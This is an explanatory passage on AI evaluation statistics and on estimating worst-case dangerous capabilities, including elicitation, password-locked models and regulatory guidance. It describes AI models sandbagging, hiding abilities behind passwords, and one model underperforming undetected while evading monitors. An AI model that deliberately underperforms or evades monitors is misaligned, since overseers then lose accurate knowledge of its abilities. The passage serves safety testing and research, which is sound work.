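If two models each score near 50% and their scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has the same standard error as a single model's score. One model must then lead by about 18 points on 30 questions, or 4.4 points on 500, for the 95% interval to exclude zero. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the true standard error can be much larger. Miller found it was about three times as large on one reading benchmark.

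The simple formula also fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations and found that its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula is worst when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 89% to 100%.

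Repeated runs reduce only part of the error. A reasoning model samples its answers, so it can pass a question once and fail it the next time. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Even with unlimited runs, some error would remain because a different 30 questions would give a different average. If question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller's method gives a standard error of 5.3 points for this remaining error.

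Using more questions reduces both sources of error. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-1.7B with three evaluation seeds, each averaged over eight answers per question. Across the seeds, scores on one mathematics competition, HMMT 2025, ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, while the average over that competition and three years of AIME ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

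Adaptation adds another source of chance, because the same training with a different random seed produces a different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds in LoRA training of a 35-billion-parameter model was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. The paper estimates that researchers would need about 11 training runs of each version being compared to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Other models may need fewer runs, since this one routes each token through only some of its components, which could amplify the variation. Even so, scoring one adapted copy ten times doesn't measure the variation between training runs, which is a further reason to repeat the whole adaptation when models' scores are close.

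Picking the best checkpoint by its test score turns this variation into a bias. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the earlier formula for the best of several scores gives a top score about 14 points too high on 30 questions, or 3.4 on 500. The real inflation is smaller, but it favours whichever model the tester saved and scored most often. If there are no validation questions for choosing the checkpoint, the tester should fix the number of training steps in advance.

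### What to report

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues compare figures on train-test overlap to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their results. In 2024, they examined the main models of 30 developers and found that only nine developers met their standard for reporting overlap. Four of these had open training data, and the other five had published overlap figures and described their method.

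Someone who adapts other people's models usually cannot supply this information about pretraining. They do control the adaptation data, though, and have no good reason to leave its overlap with the test unreported. A full report should contain:

1. The scores before and after adaptation, measured with the same prompts, grader and sampling settings. Miller suggests giving the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses below each score, with a separate table for the differences between models.
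2. A learning curve for each model, with at least three amounts of training. If the curves are still rising at different rates, the result depends on where the tester stopped.
3. The adaptation data, how the tester searched it for test questions, and how many matches turned up. This is also the place for the unfinished-question check and any results on new questions.
4. The tuning effort for each model, including every learning rate tried, the questions used to choose between them, and any runs that failed.
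5. The number of training runs and evaluation runs, with the spread of the results as well as the average.
6. The results of the control tasks and of the unrelated test for lost skills. For majority-vote training, add the counts of final answers that would reveal a collapse.
7. The code, prompts and complete outputs.
8. The exact claim, including the kind and amount of training behind it.

A claim limited to what was measured might read, "After SFT on 2,000 four-option questions about other subjects, model A scored 6 points higher than model B on this 500-question science test (95% interval 2 to 10, five training runs each)." If the lead was about the same with 500 and 8,000 training examples, the report can add that. A claim that model A has more scientific knowledge would need further evidence, such as a similar lead on new questions in another format.

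## Estimating the most a model could do in a safety assessment

A tester can show that a model is able to do something dangerous with one convincing success, but showing that it is unable to means ruling out every better result that another prompt, tool or round of training might have produced. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Better elicitation could only have confirmed that result, but a finding that the model was below the Critical level would have depended on how hard the testers had tried.

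In the notation of the bias formula, a model's observed score S is its elicited ability C minus its elicitation gap u. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of T, and U is the largest gap the tester considers plausible. The tester can conclude that C is below T only if

S + U < T

If T is 60 and the model scores 45, the result is reassuring when U is 10, since 45 + 10 is below 60, but not when U is 20, since 45 + 20 is above it. Any ability the test misses makes the model look safer than it is, because there is no second model in the assessment whose gap could cancel out the first.

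A score of zero also needs a margin. If a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### From a test score to an upper bound

Redwood Research breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of security flaws a model might secretly insert into the company's code each month. The developer then picks a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, tries to elicit the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate the original risk. Elicitation can bound only the proxy score, so even perfect elicitation is little help in estimating the risk if the proxy is poor.

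The developer may want to set an upper limit on what people could do with the model or what the model might do by itself. For misuse by people, Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers' labour and skills with those of the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than the lone terrorists it represents, and can read the same new research, but it does not have more than the whole open-source community. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve, but nobody can recall weights that are already public.

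Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder. Developers often prompt a helpful-only version, which they have trained to comply with any request. Redwood Research sets out three claims that would justify relying on this:

1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. These include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), reluctance to do harm, and imitating what a typical person would manage.
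2. Helpful-only training removes most of them. This is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, which would show up on many training tasks. It is much less plausible for sandbagging on a few important tests.
3. Whatever remains is unlikely. The developer might argue that the model cannot work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected.

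Redwood Research wrote that the models of the time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. That part of the argument has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that the model tends to sandbag unprompted, but developers can no longer assume that such a model is incapable of sandbagging.

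The alternative is to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one. The developer then has to argue that any underperformance on the test would also occur in training, that the training signal penalises it, and that the penalty removes it. Redwood Research describes how each claim could fail.

If five of ten dangerous tasks are used for training and the other five for testing, a model might underperform on just one of the test tasks, and the training would never correct it. Making the two sets more alike reduces that risk but makes the training more likely to teach the model the ability being tested.

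The training signal can also set too low a standard. Human demonstrations do not help if people wouldn't use the model's best approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. RL lets a model find its own approach, but it can reward only what the model tries, and a model could avoid its best strategies. Human overseers can reduce this problem by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them.

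Even with a good signal, there may be too few examples for training to work. Redwood Research considers such ordinary failures more worrying than a model that cleverly interferes with its own training. It treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question.

### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

Normally nobody knows a model's full ability, so nobody can tell how much of it a test has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got round this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. The success of an elicitation method is

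share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) ÷ (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested models on programming problems, competition mathematics, MMLU questions and explaining the mistake in a piece of code. On the tasks with long answers, SFT on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. With enough good examples, the models came close to their scores with the password on every task except explaining mistakes.

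Training a model on one domain in which the researchers had hidden its ability often restored its hidden ability in others, even when each domain had its own password. Training on an unrelated domain, where no ability had been hidden, worked poorly.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the password-locked models surpassed that model but often remained far below their true ability, however many examples they saw. This matters for safety tests of the strongest models, because the available demonstrations may be worse than what the model can already do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on the outputs of an earlier Claude model, and say their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

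When the researchers had no good examples but could mark answers right or wrong, RL recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward because it was imitating a very weak model. A failed RL run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods, using password-locked models and a second kind called circuit-broken models. Le, Tan and Williams-King summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning could each recover the hidden ability, but steering (changing the model's internal state as it runs) could not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues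 recommended fine-tuning for this reason.

Le and colleagues have since overturned part of the earlier finding on steering. Their method sets an internal signal to the level it has when the model is performing honestly, whereas the earlier method added a fixed amount to the signal. On multiple-choice questions, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also recovered hidden programming ability in three models specialised for code, but was unreliable on a general reasoning model and failed on a circuit-broken model.

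The new method needs no labelled answers or changes to the weights, but it does need a few examples of the model performing honestly. Le and colleagues could get these with the password. Someone testing an unfamiliar model has no password and would first have to find another way to make it perform well, at least occasionally. For now, fine-tuning is more practical when the tester has the weights and good examples.

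### Does trained concealment resemble unfamiliarity?

Password-locked models and models unfamiliar with a test both score below their ability, and a little training can raise their scores a lot. But they differ in ways that could make an elicitation method look more reliable than it is.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. Even without the password, the models made recognisable attempts at the tasks, which gave RL something to reward. A model with a naturally hidden ability might make no such attempts. In a small artificial task, models trained with the restriction from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning.

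The earlier results on MMLU also suggest that ordinary unfamiliarity with a task can take more training to remove than a password lock. A few hundred examples unlocked the password-locked model, whereas the older models in the 56-model study were still improving between 16,000 and 64,000 examples. This comparison is rough, since many of those models were smaller and may have been learning new material. But a tester who based the amount of training on the password experiments could easily stop too soon.

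In another respect, concealment is harder to deal with than unfamiliarity. A model's unfamiliarity with a task does not depend on the purpose of the test, but a sandbagging model might do well in training and badly on the few questions that matter.

Some underperformance falls between the two. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers can cause it by accident. A failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide that knowledge, and training a model not to refuse may stop open refusals but leave it giving worse answers without saying so. The second possibility is a particular problem for tests that rely on a helpful-only version of the model.

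Experiments with trained concealment are most useful for rejecting methods. If a method cannot recover an ability known to be present, testers cannot rely on it to show that an ability is absent. Success is weaker evidence that a method works, especially if all the test models hide their abilities in the same way. Le and colleagues found that concealment produced by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left different traces inside a model, and a correction fitted to one kind did not work on another. Redwood Research notes that these experiments can only cover abilities researchers already know how to observe, which may exclude those of a much stronger model.

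### Fine-tuning a model to find its worst case

OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a skilled attacker who has data, strong RL software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used RL to train the model to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

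On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline, so testing only the released model would have missed its knowledge. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others. Across four external tests, its average was about the same as o3's.

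Cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's score on the hardest practice challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. Supervised fine-tuning, choosing the best of several proposed actions and other methods added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools, which the model's earlier training was already meant to correct.

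To keep the cybersecurity scores valid, the researchers trained on easier challenges, held the professional ones back for the final test, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone working in private might be able to make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would risk detection.

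According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either area even after this training. This is much better evidence than a direct evaluation would have provided, but it does not establish a strict upper bound. Wallace and colleagues say that larger training sets, better tools or additional pretraining could have raised the scores further.

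OpenAI also didn't give the rival open models the same training, so their scores understate what they could do. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is an error on the cautious side when deciding whether a release adds risk. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. If that judgement rested on weak elicitation, the mistake would carry over to the comparison.

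### What guidelines and developers say about effort

METR's 2024 guidelines turn elicitation into a procedure that others can check. Testers improve the model on development tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort its failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures, such as refusals, crashes or a cut-off prompt, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Testers fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
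- Real failures, such as faulty technical reasoning, have no obvious fix. Testers try to correct them on the development tasks but leave any that remain on the test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. An example is a model that checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Testers may treat these as spurious, or fix them on the development tasks and accept what remains.

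Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability, since the model might have failed later for a real reason. Erring in this direction is sensible when the tester needs an upper bound. METR also asks testers to try their procedure on a well-known model and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. Testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team would then try to do so.

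The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risks of underelicitation and sandbagging. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario, and match the tools and surrounding software the model is likely to have in use. The code lists fine-tuning among the possible elicitation methods.

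The code also requires developers to give their testers adequate resources, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It sets no budget for elicitation, although its rules on protecting model weights define a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

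Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose with the code's requirements. The measures it found include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts.

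In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and report negative results as well as positive ones. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If a tester left out an improvement of that size, the model could appear a generation less capable than it is.

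In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, reported that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. The released version refused, so its score could not have supported that conclusion. The system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports on a helpful-only version in this test.

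In its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts every detected refusal as a success, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly and refuses 25%, its adjusted score is 75%. This is an upper bound on what the model would have scored in the same set-up without refusing. It doesn't account for possible gains from better prompts or further training, or for the model underperforming without refusing.

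Adjusted scores are also a poor measure of progress. Suppose an older model answers 55% of questions correctly and refuses 5%, for an adjusted score of 60%. The newer model in the example then appears to be 15 points better, although it gave fewer correct answers. The post suggests that most of GPT-6 Astra's large gains on these tests came from this adjustment.

### Matching the effort to the threat

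More elicitation does not always make a safety assessment more accurate. With enough expert data and computing power, a tester could teach a model skills it did not have on release. The assessment would then measure what a well-funded group could build from the model, which may be very different from what an ordinary user could get it to do. A developer who ignored this difference might withhold a useful model or add restrictions that bring little benefit.

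Suppose a test has a danger threshold of 60, and a model scores 35 with good prompts, 48 after $50,000 of fine-tuning and 66 after $5 million of training. If the weights are secure and outsiders cannot fine-tune the model, the relevant score for misuse by customers is 35 plus a margin. If the weights are public and the threat is a small group with little money, it is 48 plus a margin. The score of 66 is relevant only if the threat includes someone able to spend millions. UK AISI adds that malicious actors differ in technical skill and in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers.

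Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it matters less here than in a comparison of models. If an attacker has the resources to teach the model a dangerous skill, the developer has to include that skill in the estimate. But when the concern is what the released model might do by itself, training that adds the skill makes the risk estimate too high. This is why METR warns against training a model on solutions to the test tasks, even though it wants thorough elicitation.

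A developer can also ask how much a release would add to what is already available. The group with $5 million could start from another open model, and if that model would also reach 66, releasing a new one adds little. To find out, the developer would have to give both models the same training, which Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do. They warn against relying only on this comparison, because several releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.
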